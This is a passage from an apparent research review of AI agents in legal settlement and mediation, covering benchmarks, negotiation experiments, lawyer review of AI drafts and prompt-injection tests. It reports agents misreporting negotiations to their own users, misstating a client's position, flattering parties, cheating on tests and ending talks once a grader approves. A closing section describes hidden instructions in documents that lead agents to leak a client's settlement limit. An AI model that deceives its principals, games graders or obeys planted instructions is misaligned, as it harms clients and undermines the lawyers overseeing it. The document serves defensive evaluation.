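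The hardest tasks were searches with several filters. None of the models found a judgment on CanLII, a Canadian case-law site, when given a date range and an exact length of 23 pages. Tan and Benyekhlef report that most searches failed because the models didn't combine the filters correctly or stopped early. An AI settlement agent could have similar trouble finding an entry in a county's land records if it had only a parcel number and an approximate date.

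These models are now old, and general computer use has improved. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of general computer tasks. The best LegalWebAgent score was higher, but on different tasks, so the scores do not show that Astra is worse than GPT-4o at legal forms. Neither score shows how often a current agent could file a document on a particular court's website, so a law firm would have to test that on a practice version of the site.

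### Completed tasks with forbidden side effects

Tan and Benyekhlef recorded whether each task succeeded and how many steps, seconds and tokens it took. These measures do not show whether the agent also did something unwanted. For example, it might book the right appointment but leave a duplicate, or upload the client's whole file when the form required only the contract.

Some newer tests count these errors. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA, which has agents work in simulated business programs and scores the share of objectives they complete without breaking set limits. Its EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA test grades the final state of the databases.

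A test that checks only the final state can still miss a disclosure. An agent could send the builder's lowest acceptable sum to the owner's lawyer while arranging a session, and the calendar could still look correct. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) therefore argues that testers should examine the whole run, including what the agent retrieved, what it did and who received the information.

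OpenAI tests its models on difficult business scenarios in which an agent might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model produced 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% fewer than Claude Fable 5.1, but it gives no absolute rates. Astra's rate would be about 5.5% if Sol's was 50%, or about 0.55% if Sol's was 5%. A law firm would need the actual rate, preferably for legal work, to decide how closely to supervise the agent.

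OpenAI also lets organisations restrict the agent to approved websites, control uploads and downloads, and require approval before actions with serious effects. These controls are useful even with a reliable model. For example, if uploads were blocked, an agent could read a court's records but not file a document there.

### Steps that can and cannot be undone

Approval matters most for actions that a later correction cannot fully reverse.

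| Step | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Private hold in the mediator's calendar | Delete it | Nothing |
| Unsubmitted form on a court website | Discard it | Usually nothing |
| Invitation to both sides | Cancel it | Everyone has seen the time, title and guest list |
| Ordinary settlement offer by e-mail | Withdraw it before the other side accepts | The other side knows the figure |
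| Formal offer under Minnesota's Rule 68 | It is irrevocable for 14 days | The other side can accept it |
| Court filing | Ask the court to strike or seal it | The opponent may already have a copy |

A small typing error can become serious when an agent serves a settlement offer. Suppose a defendant's agent serves a federal Rule 68 offer for $72,000 when the client authorised $27,000. If the claimant accepts in time, either side can file the offer and the acceptance, and the clerk must then enter judgment. The defendant could ask a judge to correct the mistake, but this would cost money and might fail.

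Many websites show a review page before the final submission. The agent can fill in the form, save it and stop at that page, where a person compares the entries with the documents and presses the final button. LegalWebAgent's form task included the final submission, so its success rate covers both filling in the form, which a person can easily correct, and submitting it, which they may not be able to undo.

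Waiting for approval can also cause an irreversible loss. If an agent prepares the claimant's acceptance on 23 December and the lawyer doesn't look at it until 29 December, the offer will have expired. The agent should send the approval request early, state the deadline in it and name a second person to contact if the lawyer doesn't reply.

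## Experiments with people and simulated parties in a dispute

Even if an agent writes a complete proposal, cites good law and books the right date, the parties might be no closer to settling. In the most encouraging experiment with people, both sides accepted an AI's additions to their deal in 65 of 75 cases. Other experiments suggest that AI preparation can lead a party to hold out by flattering them, and that people with a weaker agent get worse prices without noticing. All these experiments used invented disputes, games or small sales, and none followed a lawsuit from one session to the next.

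### An AI mediator in a dispute over a jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer, who believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey and wanted a refund. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. An AI mediator (GPT-5) could step in after any message in 55 of the disputes, and a novice human mediator hired online could do so in 50. The other 59 had no mediator.

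Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four issues according to how much each one mattered. The buyer always used the same division. A side's score is Σ wᵢℓᵢ, where wᵢ is the number of points it gave issue i and ℓᵢ is how far it got its way on that issue, from 0 to 1. If anyone walks away, both sides score zero. Suppose a seller cares most about the buyer's review:

| Issue | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Agreed term | Buyer scores | Seller scores |
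|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 20 | Full refund | 57 | 0 |
| Buyer's review | 14 | 60 | Buyer removes it | 0 | 60 |
| Seller's review | 16 | 10 | Seller removes it | 16 | 0 |
| Apologies | 13 | 10 | Both apologise | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | 86 | 70 |

The buyer and seller together score 156. A partial refund, which counts as 0.5, would lower the buyer's score by 28.5 points and raise the seller's by only 10, reducing their combined score to 137.5.

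Hale and Gratch measured the potential for such trades as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of points. The potential is 0 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions and 1 when they care about entirely different issues. In this example it is about 0.44. It would be only about 0.08 for a seller with the average preferences in the experiment, because that seller also cared most about the refund.

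When the potential was high, disputes with an AI mediator tended to produce higher joint scores than those with a human mediator, but the evidence is marginal (p = 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). A walk-away counts as zero, so a higher joint score can reflect more agreements rather than better ones.

The AI suggested a trade-off in 38% of its opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it offered the parties two packages: an apology, a changed review and a 20% store credit, or a full refund on return of the jersey. In a typical message, a human mediator told both sides that they would have to compromise. The AI's more specific suggestions may explain the higher joint scores, but the experiment did not test this.

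The AI mediator did not clearly help more people settle. The parties reached an impasse in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

The AI did calm the sellers. Another model rated the emotion in their messages on a scale from 0 to 1, and negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI's interventions to 0.18 after them. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. The model's ratings agreed moderately with people's ratings for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness, so the result is most credible for anger.

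All the mediators, human and AI, could see how each side had divided its points. A real mediator has to learn this in caucus and keep it confidential. The experiment also cannot show how the AI compares with a trained mediator.

### New terms after a first deal

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) paired 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain by chat. Some pairs kept the deal they reached. For the others, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence to find out what it wanted and drafted a new version, which replaced the first deal only if both sides accepted it.

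Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. People in the AI group rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the other group. They also thought the deal was fairer.

The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It added terms such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 20 of the 158 original deals had any clause besides the price, and most of those clauses just restated the price or who would own the domain. Much of the AI's contribution was therefore ordinary drafting that the parties had not done.

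A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could demand more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can safely mention the deadline. In 1985 the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed improving a deal after it is settled, a method he called the "post-settlement settlement", but earlier software had little success with it. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of one such system, Inspire, in which 163 pairs had room to improve their deal and only 21 did so. The pairs using Inspire had to reopen the bargaining themselves, whereas the AI gave each side a finished draft to accept or reject.

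In a legal dispute, the method fits best between a signed term sheet and the full settlement agreement. It fits less well after a session that ended without a deal, because the price is still open and both sides still have reasons to hide what they want.

The interview may also account for part of the gain in satisfaction, since the other group had no second conversation. Yang and Nyarko treat acceptance as a sign that the new terms harmed neither side. But people judged the terms immediately, in a role-play, and could have overlooked harm that would appear only when someone carried them out.

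### Preparing one party for the next session

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* is the study closest to the work done between sessions. It tested an AI that prepares one party for mediation. Mediators often skip this preparation. The paper cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, in which 34% skipped substantive talks before the first session in civil cases and 61% in family cases.

The system's four modules, all built on GPT-4o, estimate the party's priorities and mood and use them to choose questions. A critic module checks each message before the party sees it, and the mediator gets a written report at the end. The system has no information about the other side, so it could interview every party to a dispute at the same time.

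In Study 1, 38 students each played a roommate in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose in both groups. The AI inferred the students' preferences more accurately. Its root mean square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. This suggests that its reports could help a mediator, but the researchers did not test them in a joint session.

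The AI also agreed with the students too readily. Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. The students rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the human mediators, which the researchers interpret as students hardening their positions with the AI and softening them with the human mediators. The groups were small, and a higher rating could also mean that a student had worked out what mattered to them.

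For Study 2, with 22 new students, the researchers told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how the other roommates might see things. They also made the critic stricter, and it rejected 22.2% of messages instead of 2.6%. Affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human level. However, trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The paper includes no importance ratings for Study 2, so we don't know whether less affirmation made anyone more flexible.

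A chat may not be the best way to prepare someone. Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, gave 267 people a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT or a written handbook to prepare for a difficult conversation at work. The AI coach reduced fear the most, but people found the handbook easier to use and felt more empowered by it. In interviews, they liked being able to review the handbook at their own pace and complained that the AI's advice was fragmented. The study measured how ready people felt, not negotiation results, but it is still a reason to give a party a short written summary as well as a chat.

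### Flattery and one-sided drafts

Other experiments support the concern about affirmation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared flattering and non-flattering AI advice about personal conflicts. People who got the flattering advice were less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% when they read a hypothetical chat and by 10% when they chatted with the AI themselves. Yet they trusted the flattering AI more and rated its answers higher. A law firm that chose an agent by client satisfaction could therefore end up with the more harmful one.

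An agent that drafts one side's offer is especially prone to this problem because it works mostly from that side's account. Suppose that in the restaurant renovation dispute, the agent's praise persuades the builder that the chance of winning is 75% rather than 60%. The builder's minimum then rises by $18,000 without any new evidence. The agent would write a higher demand and a confident letter to justify it, and the owner might stop negotiating.

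Before the agent drafts anything, the builder's lawyer could ask it, in a separate run, to make the owner's best case from the contract and the expert's report. The flattery experiments did not test this remedy, but they give some reason to think it would help, since the flattering AI seemed less likely to prompt people to consider the other person's perspective.

### Agents that bargain for someone

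An agent can suggest an offer for its user to approve, or it can bargain alone. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in a game in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a good trade could benefit both sides. The same model served as an advisor that suggested offers, a coach that commented on the player's own offers, or a delegate that made offers without asking. Each group played one game with the model in each role.

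Only access to the delegate seemed to raise a group's total gains. The increase was about eight percentage points of the maximum possible gains, compared with earlier groups that had no AI. This result is tentative because its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons. Yet 44% of players preferred the advisor, and only 19% preferred the delegate. Players using the advisor often changed or ignored suggestions that would have produced better trades.

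The researchers assigned a value to every chip, so they could count any departure from the best trade as a loss. A real client's reasons for rejecting a clause have no such score, so the result does not mean that clients should stop editing an agent's offers. The players also had only 60 seconds per turn, of which the AI used about ten.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 11,200 simulated negotiations to compare agents that had a written description of their user's wishes with agents that could consult the user, played by another model. Consulting the user raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average, but made no significant difference in the two games in which the parties divided several kinds of items. Those games are more like a settlement with several terms than a sale at a single price.

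Agents that consulted a user were also more likely to misstate the user's position. The share that presented a flexible preference as fixed rose from 2.9% to 17.4%. In one run, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. In a settlement, a false final offer like this could end talks the client wanted to continue.

In about 13% of runs, the agent also misreported the negotiation to its own user. For example, one agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate at which agents misled their users ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and misleading them did not improve payouts. A lawyer whose agent exchanges messages with the other side should therefore read those messages before advising a client to accept.

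### When one side has a stronger model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how agents of unequal ability trade real belongings. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, without consulting them during the bargaining. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

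For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

The people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

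A tenant with a free assistant might similarly lose money to a landlord with a better one and still feel that the settlement was fair. The size of the effect in a lawsuit is unknown, because the goods were cheap, there was only a price to agree on, and Anthropic tested only its own models. Still, a party's satisfaction is a poor check on the agent's bargaining, and it is better to compare the offer with an independent estimate of what a trial would bring.

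### Simulated parties

Most mediation is confidential, so some researchers use models to play everyone involved. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* describes AgentMediation, which turned 330 Chinese civil disputes into more than 14,000 simulated mediations. When the parties had no special instructions, they all accepted the final solution in 82% of cases. That rate fell to 29% when the researchers told one party to compete, and to 11% when they told every party to compete.

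When every party was told to accommodate the others, 97% of the mediations succeeded, but satisfaction was only about 53 out of 100, slightly lower than with no instructions. Agreement alone may therefore be a poor measure of success. However, the instructions themselves partly produce these patterns, because a model that follows an instruction to compete will reject more proposals.

The simulated mediators were poor at citing relevant law. The main model, DeepSeek-V3, cited about 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for a case, and about 36% with a search tool.

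In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 972 cases from Chinese books on mediation and used some of them to train a mediator agent. In simulated mediations, it resolved 90.7% of the test cases, compared with 54% to 86% for other models, all of them small or old. But some agents ended the talks as soon as the grading model accepted the outcome, before dealing with every party's claims. In the renovation dispute, this could produce an agreement on the $72,000 that leaves out who will repair the defective work.

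A simulated party has no money at stake and may be more agreeable than a person. In the jersey experiment, 53% of disputes between a human seller and the AI buyer ended without a deal, compared with 18% of AgentMediation's simulations with no special instructions. The disputes were different, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to use a simulated success rate to predict whether real parties will settle.

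Simulations are also a poor guide to how satisfied the parties would be. In AgentMediation, the AI judge's assessments of satisfaction agreed only weakly with those of legal experts (0.358, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experts agreed with each other about as weakly (0.344), so a mediator still has to ask a party whether a proposal is acceptable.

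## Experiments with lawyers who use and check AI work

The usual safeguard against an agent's errors is a lawyer's review of the draft. In randomised trials, law students with AI worked faster and often better, but most of these trials graded the finished work and did not count how many AI mistakes the students caught. In the closest test of checking, which used debt cases from Los Angeles, students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that students without AI had avoided.

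### What AI adds to law students' work

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two tools from 2024 on 127 law students. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI looks up legal sources first. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The six tasks included a client e-mail, a contract and an analysis of a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives these results:

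| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six tasks | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in all the finished work | 11 | 3 |

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported an earlier trial in which GPT-4 brought large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

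Hallucinations were rare relative to the roughly 250 assignments produced with each tool. Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. These totals include only the hallucinations that remained after the students edited their work. Nobody knows how many the students removed, so we can't calculate what share they caught.

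The two tools mainly improved clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Neither improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement, the task closest to writing a settlement agreement. Both saved a lot of time on persuasive letters, so a party's lawyer might gain more from an agent when writing a demand than when writing the final terms.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* summarises a newer trial with about 100 students. They first pieced together an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources. Students who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 50% to 70% better than the others, and faster. Everyone then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, and the students who had used Gemini earlier still did better.

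Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their own memos with Gemini. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. This may be partly chance, since a memo that got a lucky high mark the first time would tend to get a lower one the second time. Still, the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when tired or short of time, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*

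### Checking AI answers against a case file

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the claimant a default judgment, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt cases against seven requirements, such as whether the evidence supported the date of the last payment and whether the creditor had sued in time. For each requirement, one group also saw an AI's yes-or-no answer, with a short reason and quotations from the file.

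The group with AI judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent about a quarter less time on each. The effect on serious defects was uneven:

| What the defect should have led to | Reviews of a case with the defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| An amended complaint | 44 | 38 | 39 |

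Students who used AI corrected most of its wrong answers. They also accepted some wrong answers on points that students without AI judged correctly, but these losses were smaller than the gains from the AI's right answers.

The students' task was easier than reviewing a settlement proposal in one respect, because they had a list of questions and a quotation to check for each answer, while a lawyer reading a proposal has to decide what to question. The students also had up to ten minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's own lawyers spend about four minutes, while research assistants who applied the full guidelines took 14. In a random sample of 92 cases, the court had granted every request for judgment, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, so a human review can be too quick to catch even serious defects.

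The experiment lasted one four-hour session, and people may check less carefully after months of mostly correct answers. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether this happens.

These trials did not vary how well a draft was written, so they cannot show whether readers pay less attention when the prose is fluent. But if AI improves a draft's writing more reliably than its accuracy, a lawyer can't treat good writing as a sign that someone has checked the facts.

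### Source links, warnings and second checkers

An AI's explanation can make its mistakes more convincing. Worledge and colleagues cite research on other tasks, including a study of clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. They also cite evidence that people do better when they can check a recommendation against its source. Their system therefore finds quotations in the file first, then writes its answer from them.

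Highlighting the source may also work better than summarising it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students AI summaries or AI highlighting of legal complaints. Highlighting cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the builder's case, this supports showing the mediator her own note beside each clause instead of the agent's explanation of the clause.

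The evidence on warnings is weaker. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. The experience may have made them more careful, but students who check more are also more likely to find invented citations. The survey doesn't show whether a warning printed above a draft would make people check more often.

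A second AI can help check citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested several agents on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but about 59% of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, found 63% of the errors, and 24% of its flags were false alarms. Errors were much more common in the test than in real briefs, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in practice. GPT-5 was worst at spotting wrong page references, finding 53% of them, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

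Liu and colleagues tested the agents alone, so their results don't show how much a lawyer would gain from the flags. A citation checker examines only what the draft cites, so it can't detect a case or payment that the draft should have mentioned but didn't.

### When review costs more than drafting

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the time lawyers spend checking AI output will often cancel out the time AI saves. Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that it rests on no new empirical evidence.

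Whether it holds for a settlement proposal depends on what the proposal contains. Suppose the builder's lawyer needs one with four authorities (cases or statutes) and 15 figures (sums and dates). The times below are assumptions, in minutes:

| Job | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case file | 45 | 45 |
| Finding and reading the authorities, 15 each | 60 | – |
| Checking the agent's authorities, 6 each | – | 24 |
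| Writing the proposal, including its figures | 45 | – |
| Checking the agent's figures, 2 each | – | 30 |
| Instructing the agent, reading and correcting its draft | – | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 129 |

The agent saves 21 minutes. If the lawyer checks the draft without reading the file, the agent saves 66 minutes, but 45 of those come from skipping the file. That lawyer could confirm every figure in the draft and still miss the owner's $9,000 deposit. A lawyer who read the file before the session doesn't need to reread it with either method, so the agent saves 21 minutes in that case too.

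Most of the time saved comes from the legal authorities, because finding one takes 15 minutes and checking one takes six. If the proposal needs only one authority, it takes 105 minutes by hand and 111 with the agent. Worledge and colleagues similarly suggest using AI where people can check an answer faster than they can find it.

Unnecessary citations also cancel out the time saved. If the agent cites eight authorities where the lawyer would have used four, the work takes 153 minutes, three more than by hand. This could easily happen, since Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document than older ones and chose less familiar cases. The lawyer could instruct the agent to limit the number of authorities, or delete the ones the proposal doesn't need instead of checking them.

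Agents can save little time on short jobs. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a contract-drafting test in which lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task by hand. At the rates above, checking one authority and two figures takes ten minutes, so an agent would save time only if instructing it and reading its draft took less than three minutes.

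If software recalculated the sums and showed the source of each date, cutting the time to check a figure from two minutes to one, the saving on the original proposal would rise from 21 minutes to 36. The lawyers in the contract-drafting study seem to want this kind of help, since 35% named easier checking as the change that would most increase their use of AI, compared with 21% who named accuracy. Having a second lawyer repeat all the checks of authorities and figures would add 54 minutes, so this makes sense only where a mistake would be expensive.

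### Whether a reviewer can find what is missing

The trials support the view that an imperfect draft can be useful. Students finished sooner with AI even though they had to read and edit its work, and the Los Angeles students corrected most of the mistakes they were shown. Alexander (2026) reports on 50 complex tasks in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*. Each would take a lawyer an estimated six hours. An agent from Thomson Reuters, Alexander's employer, finished each in under eight minutes, and experienced lawyers preferred its answer to an expert's on nearly 40% of them. That would leave several hours for checking, although Alexander does not report how long checking took.

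The main objection is that lawyers may miss omissions more often than other errors. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a reader can check an invented case or a misquoted source, but nothing in a draft shows that the agent left out a fact or a case. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. This matters for settlement drafts because missing facts were among the most common failures in Geng and Liu's tests. But Williams also says that no study has measured how easily lawyers detect legal AI's errors, so the objection is untested.

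A reviewer does not necessarily have to redo everything. A checklist written before the draft can prompt the reviewer to ask about missing information, such as whether the owner has already paid anything. The debt cases give mixed evidence on how well this works. Several of the seven requirements are not met if the creditor leaves out a fact or its proof. Students using the checklist and the AI caught 31 of 32 defects concerning the last payment and the time limit, but only three of six in the record of who had owned the debt.

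Software can produce such a list from the file. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking summaries of depositions, the transcripts of witnesses' sworn testimony before trial. A model extracts the key facts from the transcript, and the program shows the lawyer which of them the summary covers fully, partly or not at all, with a link to the page and line. Farzi and colleagues have not tested it with users. The list could also leave out the same fact as the summary, especially if similar models write both.

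The evidence therefore supports delegating a proposal to an agent when the lawyer knows the file, but gives little support for reviewing only the draft. To resolve the disagreement, researchers could give practising lawyers the same case file, as it stood between two mediation sessions, and randomly assign them to write the proposal by hand, review an agent's draft, or review the draft with a checklist made from the file. Some drafts would contain planted errors of both kinds, such as a wrong instalment date and a missing deposit, modelled on mistakes that agents make. Others would contain none, so that the researchers could count false alarms. Graders who did not know which method was used would count the errors left in each final proposal, and the researchers would record all the time spent, including time spent on corrections.

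The experiment needs a group writing by hand because lawyers forget things too. If the reviewed drafts took less time and left out no more than the handwritten ones, Williams's objection would be much weaker. If reviewers corrected the dates but their final drafts left out the deposit more often than the handwritten ones, the objection would be right, and the checklist group would show whether a checklist helps. The researchers would need about 80 planted errors of each kind to reliably detect a difference between catching 80% of the wrong facts and 60% of the missing ones, and more if some lawyers are much better reviewers than others.

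## Tests with hostile documents and with chances to cheat

A lawyer reviewing a draft cannot tell from it whether the agent also sent a message, opened the wrong file or skipped a check. Security tests and cheating tests measure this conduct directly. In late 2026, attacks hidden in office files succeeded in 2.4% to 91.4% of runs, depending on the model. Without an attacker, agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. Neither range can be taken as the rate for settlement work, where an opponent writes many of the files but an agent rarely has an automatic score to game.

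### How a planted instruction becomes a leak

In the renovation dispute, the builder's agent has to read the restaurant owner's draft. It may also have access to the builder's minimum of $47,000 and the lawyer's e-mail. If someone has hidden an instruction in the draft, the agent may mistake it for a request from the builder's lawyer and send the minimum to the owner. The leak requires hostile text, a secret and a way to send it.

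*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection because the instruction is in content that the agent retrieves. The model reads that content and its principal's request as one stream of text, with no reliable sign of who wrote which part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an e-mail whose hidden text makes an agent forward private messages when its user wanted only a summary of the inbox.

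| Route | Why the agent opens it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's draft | To compare it with the last version | The agent reveals the client's limit, or fails to flag a changed clause |
| Web page | To check a rule or use a court's website | Client facts go to an outsider |
| Calendar invitation | To find a time for the next session | The reply reveals other appointments |
| E-mailed attachment | To find sums and dates | The agent forwards other files, or uses a false figure |

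The opposing lawyer may not know about the attack, since a contractor or an expert could have supplied the file. Browsing adds risk because, as Anthropic points out, every page, advertisement and embedded document can carry an instruction.

### How often the attacks work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attacks are meant to steal data, lock files for ransom or change systems without permission. PromptArmor ran each case five times. The attacks' success rate was 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. Grok 4.5 did worst, at 91.4%. The rate against its successor, Grok 4.7, was 33.3%, so a firm that stays on an old model may be taking a much larger risk.

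According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. In PromptArmor's test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 10.0% of runs. PromptArmor sells AI security and has an interest in high success rates, while developers have an interest in low ones.

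The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would pass all 129 scenarios about one time in 20 if the scenarios were independent. A zero can also result from weak attacks. PromptArmor describes its benchmark as the only known one in which any attack on Gemini 4 Carbon worked.

OpenAI's figures show why files from outside deserve special care. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If these are the shares of attacks that the model resisted, about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

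Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, described by VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated programs through the screen without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, that figure would have reached 86% after ten attempts (1 − 0.822^10), so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. This gives some support to preferring connectors over computer use, although the coding test did not involve legal connectors.

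An opponent who has the same product could try 200 drafts on it in private and send only the one that worked. The success rate over many attempts therefore matters even when only one file arrives.

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that no agent system was secure against these attacks. The attacks' success rates against the best models have since become low, but that is only partly reassuring when one success permanently reveals the lowest settlement a client would accept.

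### Keeping one party's secrets from another

A mediator's agent faces a harder version of the problem, because it must keep each party's secrets from the others. The security company Reco tested something similar with an agent that ran on Anthropic's Fable in Salesforce's customer-records software. The agent's instructions were to treat the contents of records as data and never to obey them. A note planted in one company's record still led it to search for another company's deals, even though the user's request had nothing to do with them.

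In the renovation dispute, text in the builder's submission might similarly lead the mediator's agent to open the owner's caucus notes. Reco's account describes a single demonstration and gives no failure rate, but it supports keeping the two folders apart.

A false claim of consent might also work. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. If the builder's lawyer writes that the owner has agreed to share a figure, the agent should look for that consent in the mediator's own record and ask her if it is missing.

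The agents in Zou and colleagues' scheduling tests each worked for one person, so none had to keep two people's secrets apart. A mediator could run a closer test by putting invented limits in the two caucus folders, having the agent write 100 proposals and searching them for those sums. Even if she found none, the leak rate could still be up to about 3%. The search would also miss a proposal that lets a reader work out the limit without stating it. To test for that, she could ask colleagues to guess each side's limit, some from the joint record alone and others from the record and the proposal. If the second group guesses better, the proposals are leaking information about the limits.

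### Defences and their costs

According to a summary by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance is to design the system so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage. For settlement work, that means limiting what the agent can read and whom it can contact in each run.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on text and actions | Some of the attacks | They may also block harmless files |
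| Separate workspaces | A run leaking secrets that it never received | The lawyer has to carry results from one run to the next |
| Read-only access | Filing, editing and sending | A person has to do all of these |
| List of permitted recipients | Messages to strangers | Someone has to keep the list up to date |
| No sending in a run that has read outside material | A message that a hostile file has prompted | A person has to send almost everything, because most settlement runs read such material |

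Filters have the clearest measured result. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That rate is still too high for a lawyer to trust the model with a client's bottom line.

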